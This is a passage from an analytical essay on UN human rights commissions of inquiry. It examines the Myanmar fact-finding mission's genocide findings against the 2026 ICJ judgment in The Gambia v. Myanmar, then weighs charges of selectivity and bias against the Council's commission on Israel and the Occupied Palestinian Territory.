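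The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) concluded that there was "sufficient information to warrant the investigation and prosecution of senior officials" in the army's chain of command, so that a court could determine their liability for genocide. The mission's longer report stated that "the factors allowing the inference of genocidal intent are present".

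The mission did not state in either sentence that genocide was committed. It explained that genocide cannot be found "in the abstract", because a particular person must have had the intent, and that it had not concluded that any individual did. It also said that finding reasonable grounds to conclude that a crime had occurred meant that a prosecutor would have enough to open a criminal investigation and prepare a case.

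A year later, the UN Human Rights Council's *Detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2019) went further and considered the responsibility of the state instead of individual officers. A state is responsible for what its army does, so the mission could reach a conclusion about Myanmar without first deciding whether a particular general was guilty. It concluded "on reasonable grounds" that Myanmar was "responsible for carrying out acts of genocide with genocidal intent", and it referred to the government's "prior commission of genocide".

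The 2019 conclusion therefore amounts to a finding that genocide was committed, but only at the mission's standard of proof. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, was right to keep the word "alleged" when it reported the findings.

The mission adopted firmer language without a major discovery about the events of 2017. It wrote that there was "no reasonable conclusion to draw, other than the inference of genocidal intent", but referred readers to its 2018 reasoning for this. Its new evidence was mainly about the aftermath. The authorities had kept the discriminatory laws and continued to bulldoze Rohingya villages. Seven soldiers sentenced to ten years for killing ten Rohingya at Inn Din were free after less than a year, while two Reuters journalists who had investigated the killings were imprisoned for 18 months.

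The mission thought this conduct strengthened the inference about 2017 and showed that the state still had genocidal intent. The second conclusion is less persuasive, because the mission had documented no violations of similar gravity in the previous year, and Myanmar had discriminated against the Rohingya for decades without killing on the scale of 2017. The later conduct is strong evidence of persecution and impunity, but weaker evidence of a continuing intent to destroy the group.

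### Which test applies to a commission

Lawyers disagree about whether commissions should follow the ICJ in requiring that genocidal intent be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. Those in favor cite the gravity of the charge. Public trust in both commissions and courts may also suffer if a commission finds genocide and a court later rejects the claim on the same facts.

The opposing argument is that the test follows from the criminal standard of proof and is not specific to genocide. If another reasonable explanation remains, there is still reasonable doubt. The Yugoslavia tribunal also applied the test to ordinary facts, such as whether a defendant in the *Čelebići* case had taken part in a beating. On this view, a body with a lower standard of proof has no reason to adopt the test. ICC judges, for example, do not apply it when they issue an arrest warrant.

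The second argument is stronger. The Genocide Convention also requires states to prevent genocide once there is a serious risk of it, and a commission that waited for enough proof for a final judgment would often report too late. But readers need to know whether a commission has ruled out other explanations or found only that genocide is one of several possibilities.

The Myanmar mission linked the "only reasonable inference" test to the criminal standard, but it still rejected every alternative to genocidal intent as unreasonable. It therefore seems to have applied both the criminal standard and "reasonable grounds" at once. In September 2025, the UN commission on Gaza similarly said it was applying "reasonable grounds" but also described genocidal intent as the only reasonable inference.

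The two can be combined if they apply to different steps. Suppose a mission is 80 per cent sure that its account of the attacks is accurate. If the account is accurate, it is 95 per cent sure that the army intended to destroy the group. Ignoring the chance that the army had this intent even if the account is wrong, its confidence in the whole finding is:

0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

Intent could then be the only reasonable inference from the facts the mission found, even though the finding as a whole fell short of what a court requires. Neither commission explained its reasoning this way, so readers could easily think both had met the ICJ's standard.

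### Myanmar's response

At the Human Rights Council in September 2018, Myanmar rejected the mission, saying it would not help national reconciliation, peace or development in Rakhine (UN Geneva, 2018). The following month its ambassador told the Security Council that the mission was flawed and biased. The government said its own commission of enquiry and a military court of inquiry were dealing with the allegations, but the commission's chair had said it was not an accountability mechanism.

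Myanmar made a more substantial case at the ICJ in January 2026, describing the operations as counter-terrorism aimed at ARSA (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, 2026). Adnan adds that its lawyers argued that the short duration of the violence and its uneven spread did not fit a plan of extermination. The violence was uneven, with 277 of the 392 damaged villages in Maungdaw, one of three townships. But most of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine lived there, so a campaign against them would also have been concentrated in Maungdaw.

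### Why the mission named six generals

The mission publicly named Min Aung Hlaing, his deputy Soe Win and four other commanders connected with the operations in Rakhine. It left a longer list of suspects with the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, to be shared with credible investigators. It explained that "responsibility starts at the top", that the army and forces it controlled had committed most of the crimes, and that these commanders had effective control over the troops.

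The army's own inquiry supported this case. It cleared the soldiers of using excessive force and found that they had all "abided by the orders and directions of superior bodies". The mission replied that if this was true, the superior bodies were responsible for the crimes. Min Aung Hlaing had also visited Rakhine during the operations and received a detailed briefing, so he could hardly deny knowing about them.

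The mission was more cautious about civilian leaders, including Aung San Suu Kyi, then the de facto head of government. It said the civilian authorities had contributed to the crimes by spreading false accounts and failing to use what influence they had. But it did not have enough information to conclude, even on reasonable grounds, that they were criminally liable for assisting the army, and it called for further investigation.

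The case against the generals is also stronger for some crimes than for others. Commanders can be liable if they knew or should have known about their troops' crimes and did not try to prevent or punish them, but such liability does not show that each of the six personally intended to destroy the Rohingya. The mission sent its draft findings to the government before publication, which gave the army some opportunity to respond, but this was a poor substitute for asking each officer what he ordered and why.

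## The 2026 judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar: the mission's findings tested in court

The Gambia sued Myanmar at the ICJ on 11 November 2019, about two months after the fact-finding mission's last report. On 19 November 2026 the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in northern Rakhine State. It had never before held a state directly responsible for committing genocide (Becker and Trapp, 2026, *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*). The mission's reports were important evidence both in 2020, early in the case, and in the 2026 judgment, but the judges required much more proof for the judgment.

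### The emergency order of 2020

The Gambia, acting on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, asked the Court to protect the Rohingya while the case went on. On 23 January 2020 all 17 judges agreed. They said the Rohingya faced an ongoing threat and told Myanmar to "take all measures within its power" to prevent acts of genocide, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide*. They also ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence and report regularly on its actions.

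Adnan notes that the Court relied on the mission's reports for this order. The Gambia had to show that the rights it claimed were plausible and that there was a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. It did not yet have to prove genocide, and the judges left the question of intent for later. Findings made on "reasonable grounds" suit such a decision, since if the judges had waited for full proof, the order might have come too late to protect anyone.

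Myanmar then tried to have the case dismissed, arguing among other things that The Gambia was abusing the Court's process by acting for the organisation. The ICJ (2022) found no evidence of abuse and let the case continue, without testing the mission's findings.

In June 2020 the Human Rights Council called on the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) to cooperate with the Court. According to IIMM's *ICJ*, the mechanism gave both parties nine analytical reports, 40 detailed witness statements, two notes of meetings with military defectors and an affidavit from its head, Nicholas Koumjian. The mission had interviewed no serving soldiers, so even two notes of meetings with defectors were useful.

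The reports covered subjects such as anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook, the destruction of Rohingya land and property, and the army's Western Regional Command. A report on ARSA's weapons was directly relevant to Myanmar's defence that it had been fighting terrorists. The mechanism chose this material from a far larger collection. It considers the selection representative, but neither side could search the rest to check.

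### The argument over the reports

At the hearings in January 2026, The Gambia argued that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from the evidence, "notably" the reports of the mission and the mechanism, as 11KBW (2026), the chambers of some of The Gambia's lawyers, put it. Courthouse News reported that one of those lawyers, Philippe Sands, told the judges the remaining question was whether they were "fully convinced", which is the Court's own wording.

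Myanmar's agent, Ko Ko Hlaing, called the mission's report a "condemnation without trial", according to Impunity Watch's *Merits Hearings End in ICJ Genocide Case Between The Gambia and Myanmar*. The Financial Express' *Rohingya survivors expect UN's highest court to find Myanmar committed genocide* reports that Myanmar's lawyers called the mission biased and said its conclusions lacked the proof needed for a finding of genocide. Their lead counsel, Christopher Staker, argued that neither the mission's reports nor the statements it had collected met the standard for the Court to consider them at all, according to CNI News' *Myanmar argues Gambia's statements do not meet evidentiary standards* (2026).

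Myanmar was right that the Court could not simply adopt the mission's conclusion. But Staker's version of the argument would also have excluded the underlying evidence, and a refugee's description of a killing is no less accurate because the person who recorded it applied a lower standard of proof.

Elsewhere Myanmar's case was more moderate. Adnan reports that its lawyers said there was "nothing inherent" in a report's UN origin that gave it weight, and asked the Court to consider each report's source, method and quality and the access its authors had. The first three criteria are close to the Court's own approach in the Bosnian case, but access was an awkward one for Myanmar to raise because it had kept the mission out of the country.

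The Gambia argued that if the Court could use a UN report on Srebrenica, Myanmar's refusal to cooperate was no reason to dismiss the reports on Rakhine. This is a fair answer to a complaint that investigators never visited the villages, but it does not supply the evidence they might have found there, such as army orders. The comparison is also imperfect because the Srebrenica report could draw on classified UN files and a tribunal's forensic work, while the mission on Myanmar had nothing similar.

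The Gambia's lawyers also argued that their other material was valuable because it was consistent with the findings of the mission and the mechanism, and that the consistency made the mission's findings more reliable. Myanmar's lawyers drew attention to this argument in a passage of the pleadings quoted on the annotation website Hypothesis. But journalists, NGOs, the mission and the mechanism all relied heavily on the same refugee population, so some of the agreement may have come from the same people giving their accounts more than once.

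The parties were able to question some witnesses in person, in closed session. The Gambia called an expert and three eyewitnesses from villages the army had attacked, and Myanmar called one witness. Myanmar's lawyers could therefore question survivors, but they could not question the people the mission had interviewed anonymously.

### What the Court held on proof

Judge Hilary Charlesworth invited her colleagues to reconsider the standard of proof, but the Court kept it. It held that proving genocide takes "fully conclusive" evidence and that the certainty required depends on how serious the allegation is. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic treats this standard as indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond reasonable doubt (*Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). He thinks the Court would apply it to allegations of war crimes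 or crimes against humanity too. If so, the gap between a commission's standard of proof and the ICJ's is as large for those crimes as for genocide.

The Court then assessed the two UN bodies separately. It agreed with Myanmar that the mission's "reasonable grounds" standard called for some caution in relying on its findings, but rejected the argument that this made the reports unusable. It considered the mission's methods rigorous and, on the whole, found the mission even more credible than similar sources it had used in earlier cases.

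The judges gave "considerable weight" to reports by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). Milanovic thinks this was because the mechanism, which prepares material for criminal trials, collected its evidence to the criminal standard. The IIMM says the judges gave similar weight to its witness statements and six of its analytical reports because of its demanding methodology. It has an interest in saying so, but its account agrees with Milanovic's reading of the judgment.

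The difference probably arose partly from how much of each witness's account the judges could see, as well as from the name of the standard. A mission's report usually summarizes what an unnamed person said in a sentence or two, whereas a signed statement contains the whole account, including its gaps and hesitations, even with the name redacted. Such detail was much of what the ICC judges had found missing in the Gbagbo case.

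The ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has a separate heading on Myanmar's non-cooperation in its discussion of evidential weight. The Court also found that Myanmar had breached the 2020 order to prevent the destruction of evidence and ensure its preservation. This breach is more serious than refusing a visa to a UN investigator, because a state may normally decline to admit a commission, but the order was binding on Myanmar.

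### Tracing the findings into the judgment

The estimate of deaths shows how a mission's finding can become a judicial one. The mission compared its own information with a list compiled by refugees and with health surveys, and gave "up to 10,000 deaths" as a conservative estimate. The Court found that the evidence supported an estimate of 10,000, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide based entirely on the judgment and the joint dissent.

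AFP's *Myanmar forces killed 'thousands of Rohingya', says top UN court* (2026) put the finding more cautiously. The chambers of The Gambia's lawyers had written of "tens of thousands" of dead, well above both the mission's estimate and the one the Court accepted.

None of the nine reports the mechanism shared was about the death toll, so the figure probably still comes mostly from the camp lists and surveys of 2017 and 2018. It remains an estimate even though the court accepted it. The legal result does not depend heavily on the exact figure, because the definition of genocide sets no minimum number of victims, although the judges did treat the scale of the violence as evidence of intent.

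The Court looked most closely at the attacks on three villages, Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu, and more briefly at those on seven others. The mission had described soldiers at Min Gyi locking women in houses and setting the houses on fire. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) quotes the judges on the "burning of people in houses" and on "widespread indiscriminate shooting" during the operations. The Court examined all ten villages before assessing what the attacks had in common, which is much the same order a commission would follow.

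Not every finding survived:

| Question | Mission, 2018–19 | Court, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Up to 10,000, as a conservative estimate | The evidence supports an estimate of 10,000 |
| Villages damaged or destroyed | 392 | About 392 |
| Killing and serious harm | Both occurred | Both occurred |
| Measures to prevent births | Occurred | Not conclusively proved |
| Which part of the group Myanmar meant to destroy | Did not specify | The Rohingya of northern Rakhine, a substantial part of those in Myanmar |
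| Genocidal intent | The only reasonable conclusion | The only reasonable inference, by nine votes to six |

The finding on births most clearly shows the difference between the standards. The mission's evidence for it was thin even for "reasonable grounds", and it was not enough for the Court.

The mission also concluded that soldiers committed sexual violence partly to weaken the "social cohesion" of the Rohingya and break down their way of life. This finding caused a legal difficulty because, as Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (2026) points out, it describes an intent to destroy the group other than physically or biologically. A judge could accept everything the mission wrote about the rapes and still hold that the intent it described was not the kind genocide requires.

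### How the majority found intent

The majority looked at four kinds of evidence together:

- **The general context.** This included discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and the forced displacement itself.
- **The choice of targets.** Soldiers attacked Rohingya villages and people selectively, and the authorities settled non-Rohingya communities on land where burned villages had stood.
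- **Attacks on the foundations of the group.** The judges placed sexual violence and the targeting of children under this heading.
- **System and scale.** The attacks followed a common method across many places.

Much of this was already in the mission's reports, but the Court made limited use of the mission's material on hate speech. It counted such speech as evidence of intent, but held by 14 votes to one that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide.

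The judges then considered other explanations. They accepted that ARSA had attacked police and army posts, but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". Milanovic adds that soldiers had killed the great majority of the victims after taking them into their power, which left little room to argue that these people had died in attacks on military targets. *The only reasonable inference that can explain Myanmar's actions* (Justice in Conflict, 2026) takes its title from the majority's conclusion that this inference was "an intention to destroy".

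The majority improved on the mission's reasoning in one respect, by identifying the part of the group that Myanmar meant to destroy. This only partly answers the objection that most of the Rohingya who fled reached Bangladesh alive. The refugees came overwhelmingly from northern Rakhine, so most members of the targeted part also survived.

The other possible answer is that an army can have two aims at once. As Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, genocidal intent has to be the only reasonable inference, but it does not have to be the army's only intent. Even if the judges were 95 per cent sure that the army wanted to drive the Rohingya out, that would tell them little about genocide, because the army may have wanted to expel most of them and destroy the rest. The judges have to rule out expulsion without any intent to destroy. Klamberg says that all the judges accepted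 this distinction and disagreed about what the evidence allowed. He thinks courts should ask of each alternative explanation whether the evidence supports it and whether it excludes genocidal intent.

### The joint dissent

Six judges signed a joint dissent: Vice-President Sebutinde, Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Nolte, and Claus Kress, whom Myanmar had appointed for the case. The Gambia's appointee, Navi Pillay, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was in the majority. Among the permanent judges, the vote was therefore eight to five.

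The dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought forced displacement and collective punishment each reasonably explained the army's conduct, so intent to destroy was not the only reasonable explanation.

Displacement was the harder explanation to exclude, because most of the mission's evidence was consistent with both expulsion and destruction. The main exceptions were attacks on people already fleeing and massacres such as the one at Min Gyi.

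The mission had not considered collective punishment, which is a serious alternative explanation. An army taking revenge on a whole community for ARSA's attacks might well kill children and burn villages far from any fighting, which counter-terrorism cannot explain. Revenge fits less well with the arrival of two experienced divisions before the attacks of 25 August, though the army could have been avenging ARSA's attacks in 2016. Klamberg's test also suggests that revenge may be soldiers' reason for setting out to destroy a community, in which case it does not exclude genocide.

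The majority's inference is persuasive for villages such as Min Gyi. Extending it to the Rohingya of northern Rakhine as a whole requires a further inference, which the dissenters reasonably refused to draw.

### What the critics objected to

On the day of the judgment, Milanovic wrote in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), on EJIL: Talk!, that the majority's fidelity to the Bosnian and Croatian cases was "at times skin-deep". The majority repeated the old tests but, in his view, applied them more flexibly, blurring genocide with ethnic cleansing and persecution. He did not think the majority had expanded the definition of genocide beyond reasonable interpretation, and he left open whether its new approach to evidence was justified.

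Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, were more critical. They argue that the Court's approach makes it hard to tell ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity and genocide apart, and that it will not necessarily strengthen the Genocide Convention's protection. The concern is reasonable. If large-scale expulsion with massacres is usually enough to prove intent to destroy, the separate requirement of intent adds little. But a test that required written orders to prove intent would also give little protection.

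Milanovic also identifies a difference in the evidence that may explain part of the change. In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the ICJ worked from the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgments and had a strong incentive to stay consistent with them. There were no comparable criminal judgments for Rakhine, so the Court relied mainly on the UN's investigators and had more freedom to draw its own conclusions. Those conclusions will matter in the genocide cases still before the Court, including the one about Gaza, although most deaths in Gaza have occurred during hostilities and the Court's judges will change.

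### Whether the judgment vindicates "reasonable grounds"

The Court reached the same overall conclusion as the mission, but it had more evidence, including live witnesses and the mechanism's statements and reports. It also heard both sides argue over that evidence, with a full defence from Myanmar. The mission's reports alone might not have convinced the same judges, even though the mission could properly make its finding in 2019.

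One success also says little about how reliable such findings generally are. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that UN missions are right in 90 per cent of their gravest findings or in only 60 per cent. A single confirmed finding multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by:

0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5

The probability that the missions are right 90 per cent of the time rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. The real increase may be smaller, because states are more likely to take a case to court when the evidence is unusually strong.

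The dissent is equally poor evidence against the mission's standard. According to Milanovic, the six dissenting judges thought the evidence from the UN bodies would not conclusively establish genocidal intent "even if taken as fully proven". They disagreed with the majority about what the facts implied, so they would have voted the same way even if the mission had established every killing beyond reasonable doubt.

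### What Myanmar must do

The judges also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide, because it did nothing to restrain civilians who joined the attacks. It had also failed to punish those responsible or pass the laws the Convention requires. The judges ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects and, where warranted, prosecute them. It must also let displaced Rohingya go home safely, give back their property or provide a substitute, and pay them compensation for any remaining damage. Within two years, Myanmar must tell the Court which of these steps it has taken and how it plans to compensate the Rohingya. If the amount of compensation remains in dispute, the Court will decide it in a later phase.

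The day after the judgment, Myanmar's presidential spokeswoman called it unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026). Myanmar had responded to the mission's findings in much the same way in 2018. It was free to reject those findings, but the Court's judgment is binding and Myanmar cannot appeal it.

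## Charges of selectivity and bias against Human Rights Council inquiries

Governments that reject a commission's findings often call the inquiry biased, as Myanmar did before the ICJ ruled against it. The word covers four different charges, and they do not damage a finding equally:

- **Selection.** The Council investigates some states and ignores others that behave as badly. This would make the whole set of findings lopsided, but it would not make any of them false.
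- **Mandate.** The resolution creating the inquiry points it at one side. This usually has the same effect, though it can also produce a false finding if investigators may not examine facts on which the accused side's defence depends.
- **Members.** The commissioners had made up their minds before they started. This makes errors more likely but does not prove that they made one.
- **Evidence.** The commission accepts weaker proof against one side than against the other. This can make a finding false.

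Israel and its supporters have made all four charges against the Council's commission on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel, created in 2021.

### Which situations get an inquiry

Israel's complaint is strongest on the Council's choice of whom to investigate. From 2006 to 2021 the Council created eight inquiries wholly or mainly about Israel's conduct. The first seven were on Lebanon and the Gaza town of Beit Hanoun in 2006, the Gaza war in 2009, the aid flotilla in 2010, settlements in 2012, Gaza again in 2014, and the Gaza border protests in 2018. The eighth is the present commission, created in 2021. Libya had two commissions, in 2011 and 2020. Syria has had one, but it has lasted fifteen years, so a simple count exaggerates the difference. China has had none. The Council's agenda also has a permanent item on Israel's conduct in the occupied territories, and no other country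 has such an item. In 2007 Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, criticised the decision to single out Israel in this way.

The Council created the North Korea and Myanmar inquiries without a vote, but other proposals have been contested:

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza mission, 2009 | 33 | 1 | 13 | Passed |
| Syria commission, 2011 | 33 | 4 | 9 | Passed |
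| Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel, 2021 | 24 | 9 | 14 | Passed |
| Renewing the Yemen expert group, 2021 | 18 | 21 | 7 | Failed |
| Ukraine commission, 2022 | 32 | 2 | 13 | Passed |
| Debate on Xinjiang, 2022 | 17 | 19 | 11 | Failed |
| Iran mission, 2022 | 25 | 6 | 16 | Passed |
| Sudan mission, 2023 | 19 | 16 | 12 | Passed |

The Xinjiang vote is the clearest example of a powerful state escaping scrutiny. In August 2022 OHCHR reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in the region may amount to crimes against humanity. Western governments asked the Council only to debate the report, not to open an inquiry, and the Council rejected the proposal on 6 October. Pakistan, Indonesia and Qatar voted against it, and The Gambia, which had sued Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, abstained.

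A year earlier the Council had ended its investigation of the war in Yemen, where the experts had reported abuses by both the Saudi-led coalition and the Houthis. In 2020, after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis, African states drafted a request for an inquiry into racism and police violence in the United States, but the Council instead requested a report from the High Commissioner.

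A state's allies strongly influence whether it faces an inquiry. Israel has occupied Palestinian territory since 1967, and each new war has raised new allegations, which partly explains the Council's attention to it. But this does not explain why the Council would not even discuss Xinjiang.

None of this is a defence to a particular finding. A driver whom the police stop more often than other drivers may still have been speeding. Repeated investigation does have a cost, however, even if every inquiry is equally careful. If each had a 10 per cent chance of making a serious false finding, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such finding in eight inquiries would be:

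1 − 0.90⁸ = 0.57

A state that the Council never investigates runs no such risk.

### A mandate with no end date

Mandates have become more even-handed since 2009, when the Council's resolution on Gaza covered only Israel's conduct. The 2021 resolution, quoted by the United Nations (2025), required the commission to investigate "all alleged violations" in the Occupied Palestinian Territory and in Israel, leading up to and since 13 April 2021. The wording affects accuracy as well as fairness, because whether a strike on a building was lawful may depend on whether fighters were using it. Investigators who could not look into those fighters might report a crime where there was none.

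The resolution also called for an investigation of "root causes", including "systematic discrimination and repression based on national, ethnic, racial or religious identity". Critics can reasonably say that this wording suggests the expected answer, but the resolution did not require the commission to find such discrimination or prevent it from investigating Hamas.

More unusually, the mandate has no end date, whereas the Council must renew the commissions on Syria and Ukraine every year. In June 2022 the United States and 21 other countries objected to the open-ended mandate and called it further evidence of disproportionate attention to Israel.

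An open-ended mandate contributes to the lopsidedness but does not affect whether a finding is true. Annual renewal, as the Yemen vote showed, lets a government with enough allies end an investigation while the abuses continue. A fixed term of three or four years would be a reasonable compromise.

### Who sits on the commission

The Council's president appoints the members, and an accused government cannot formally challenge the appointments. The first three members were Navi Pillay, who chaired the commission, Miloon Kothari of India, and Chris Sidoti, who had served on the Myanmar mission.

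All three commissioners soon faced objections. UN Watch asked Pillay to step aside in 2022, pointing out that she had signed an appeal for sanctions against "apartheid Israel" before her appointment. In an interview that July, Kothari said that "the Jewish lobby" or particular NGOs largely controlled social media, and he questioned why Israel was a member of the UN. Pillay at first said that critics had misrepresented him, but he later apologised for the remark about the lobby. Sidoti had said that people threw around accusations of antisemitism like rice at a wedding.

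The members are unpaid, as on most commissions, according to UN News (2026). This removes a financial motive for bias but does not resolve a complaint about opinions they already held. Kothari's remark was a good reason to replace him, because a judge who had said something similar about one of the parties would probably have had to withdraw.

William Schabas, a Canadian law professor, resigned as chair of the Council's 2014 Gaza inquiry in February 2015 after Israel objected that he had once done paid legal work for the Palestine Liberation Organization. Mary McGowan Davis replaced him. The report she presented in June described possible war crimes by both Israel and Palestinian armed groups, but Israel still rejected it.

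The present commission's membership has also changed. Rovner (2026), in *Legal Analysis of the Pillay Commission's June 2026 Report*, notes that all three original members resigned and that Sidoti then returned. S. Muralidhar, the retired Indian judge, became chair, and Florence Mumba took the third seat. Rovner, a legal adviser at UN Watch, sees the same bias in the new commission's work. A defender could say that two new members examined the evidence and agreed with their predecessors. Neither argument is very strong, because the new members began from the earlier reports and treated the previous finding of genocide as settled.

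Prejudice would reduce the value of a finding without removing it. Take a commission that finds a grave crime 80 per cent of the time when one has occurred, and 10 per cent of the time when none has. Its finding multiplies the odds that the crime occurred by:

0.80 / 0.10 = 8

A commission eager to blame the accused might find the crime in 95 per cent of true cases and 50 per cent of false ones:

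0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9

If an allegation is initially as likely to be true as false, a finding by a fair commission raises the probability that it is true to 89 per cent, while a finding by a prejudiced one raises it to only 66 per cent. These figures are illustrative. By the same reasoning, if critics are right that commissioners favour the Palestinian side, the commissioners' findings against Hamas deserve more weight than usual.

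### What the commission found about Hamas

*Report of the Commission of Inquiry* (2026), dated May and released in June, restates the UN commission's earlier conclusions about the attack of 7 October 2023, in which at least 809 civilians died and armed groups took 251 people hostage. The commission held Hamas and other groups responsible for murder, torture, hostage-taking and deliberate attacks on civilians. It classed their treatment of the hostages as war crimes and crimes against humanity.

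The new material in that report concerned violence by non-state actors, including Israeli settlers, Hamas and other armed groups. In Gaza, the commission identified 249 cases of executions and severe violence against Palestinians in 2024 and 2025, in which at least 108 people died. It linked Hamas-affiliated forces to at least 60 of the cases (United Nations, 2026). In October 2025, for example, members of Hamas's military wing and another Hamas force publicly shot eight men from the Doghmosh clan less than two hours after the men surrendered on a reported promise of fair treatment. The commission called this the war crime of murder.

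A commission that simply wanted to protect Hamas would not have written this. But critics also object to how much space the report gave each side. By Rovner's estimate, more than half of it deals with Israeli violations against Palestinians, 34 per cent with Hamas's abuses of Palestinians, and about 9 per cent with Palestinian attacks on Israelis.

The commission's own figures give this complaint some support. From 2023 to 2025, settlers killed at least 26 Palestinians, while Palestinian groups and individuals killed 60 Israeli civilians, not counting the victims of 7 October. Settlers also injured at least 1,570 Palestinians, and the commission had already published a separate paper on the October attack, so deaths are not the only fair measure. Still, it is hard to see why the section on the 60 killings is so thin. This makes it a poor guide to what happened to Israelis, but it doesn't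 make the section on settlers wrong.

In its June statement to the Council, the UN Commission of Inquiry (2026) said these groups operated within "environments engineered by Israel". Rovner objects that this shifts the blame for Hamas's crimes. She has a point. Israel's destruction of Gaza's police and administration may have made the abuses easier to commit, but the commission itself described similar abuses by Hamas during and after earlier conflicts.

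### The genocide finding and its standard

On 16 September 2025 the UN Commission of Inquiry concluded in its *Legal analysis of the conduct of Israel in Gaza* that Israel had committed genocide there. It found that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, all except the transfer of children. It stated its standard of proof as "reasonable grounds to conclude", but also called genocidal intent the only reasonable inference from the evidence. The commission acknowledged that the ICJ would make the final determination in South Africa's case against Israel.

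The paper covered events up to 31 July 2025 and relied mainly on facts from the commission's earlier reports. The Syria commission also builds on its past work, and both commissions risk carrying over early mistakes. The commission that issued the paper also left open whether it would later examine the attack of 7–8 October 2023 as possible genocide against Israelis. It was entitled to take the questions in that order, but the order added to the impression of one-sidedness.

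The commission treated statements by Israeli leaders as direct evidence of intent, and found that President Isaac Herzog, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant had incited genocide. Such findings can depend heavily on how a statement is interpreted. Herzog, for example, said a few days after the Hamas attack that "an entire nation" was responsible, but at the same press conference denied meaning that civilians were legitimate targets. A statement like that is weaker evidence of intent than an order. The commission had not yet fully assessed statements by two ministers known for harsher language, Itamar Ben-Gvir and Bezalel Smotrich.

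Israel rejects the genocide finding as "false" and "anti-Semitic", according to Swissinfo's *UN-backed inquiry accuses Israel of 'extermination' in West Bank*. Sidoti defended the commission's method, saying that the work had taken two years and drew on more than 16,000 pieces of evidence, including verified videos that eyewitnesses had corroborated, as WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency, reported in *UN inquiry says Israel committed war crimes and genocide in Gaza* (2025). The amount of evidence does not answer the charge of bias, since investigators could still read it unfairly.

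### Whether the commission weighs evidence evenly

The best test of a double standard is to compare the commission with another body that applied the same standard to the same war. In November 2024, ICC judges found "reasonable grounds to believe" that leaders on both sides had committed crimes. They issued a warrant for Hamas's military commander, Mohammed Deif, on charges that included extermination as a crime against humanity. They also issued warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant on charges that included murder and starvation, but they could not determine from the prosecutor's material that the legal elements of extermination were met.

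The commission reached the opposite conclusion from the judges about each side. It found that Israeli forces had committed extermination in Gaza, but its summary in May 2026 lists only war crimes for the killings of 7 October. The comparison is imperfect because the judges were considering named individuals and had different evidence, but it is still the strongest support for the critics' charge. The disagreement is about the legal label, not whether people died, and it may show that the commission was too cautious about Hamas rather than wrong about Israel.

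The Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli advocacy group, examined nine of the commission's reports for a double standard. In September 2026 it argued that the commission traces Israeli violations to named officials and state policy but attributes Palestinian ones to "armed groups" or "militants", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli group challenges UN commission of inquiry over double standards*. The newspaper noted that the commission had found that Hamas led and coordinated the October attack. The institute accepts this but says the commission did not analyse Hamas's leadership in the same depth.

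The May 2026 report partly supports the institute's criticism. The commission named four Israeli ministers as responsible for funding and protecting settler outposts. It named the Hamas units behind particular attacks but withheld the names of six men who beat an activist, although four of them were senior security officials. Ministers' roles are much easier to document because their budgets and speeches are public, and commissions usually keep suspects' names confidential. Even so, readers learn more about who directs policy on the Israeli side than on the Palestinian side.

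Lack of access explains some of the imbalance. Israel has refused to cooperate with the investigators or admit them because it regards the body as structurally biased. For the May report, the commission asked Israel, the State of Palestine and the authorities in Gaza for information. The State of Palestine supplied some and commented on the text. A government that does not respond loses its chance to correct mistakes, but the commission must still look for evidence in that government's favour.

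Several complaints about the May report concern particular passages, which makes them easier to judge:

- **Casualty figures.** The commission relied on figures from the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA. Rovner cites a study by Regavim, an Israeli NGO, which found that OCHA had counted Palestinians hurt while attacking Israelis as victims of settler violence. If so, the totals are too high. But the commission investigated six settler attacks separately, and errors in OCHA's totals would not affect those findings.
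- **Percentages.** The commission reported a 133 per cent rise in killings by settlers in 2025. The number had gone from three to seven, which is too small a change to establish a trend by itself. The rise in injuries, from 362 to 832, is better evidence.
- **Nasser hospital.** The commission found that a Hamas unit had tortured Palestinians in the hospital complex, and said that this did not make the hospital a lawful target. That is right as far as it goes. But Rovner notes that a released hostage had described captives being held there, and the commission did not discuss this in its legal conclusion. Its finding should not be read as clearing the hospital of every military use.
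- **State responsibility.** The commission wrote that settler violence "may be attributable to Israel", particularly when settlers act under the state's direction or control. Its press release said it had concluded that Israel was "primarily responsible" for settlers' actions. The press release is firmer than the finding, and many more people will have read it.

Rovner also objects that the commission keeps its full list of sources on file, where outsiders cannot check it. This is a fair complaint about any commission that relies on confidential witnesses, and it applies equally to the findings against Hamas.

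### The reports of June and October 2026

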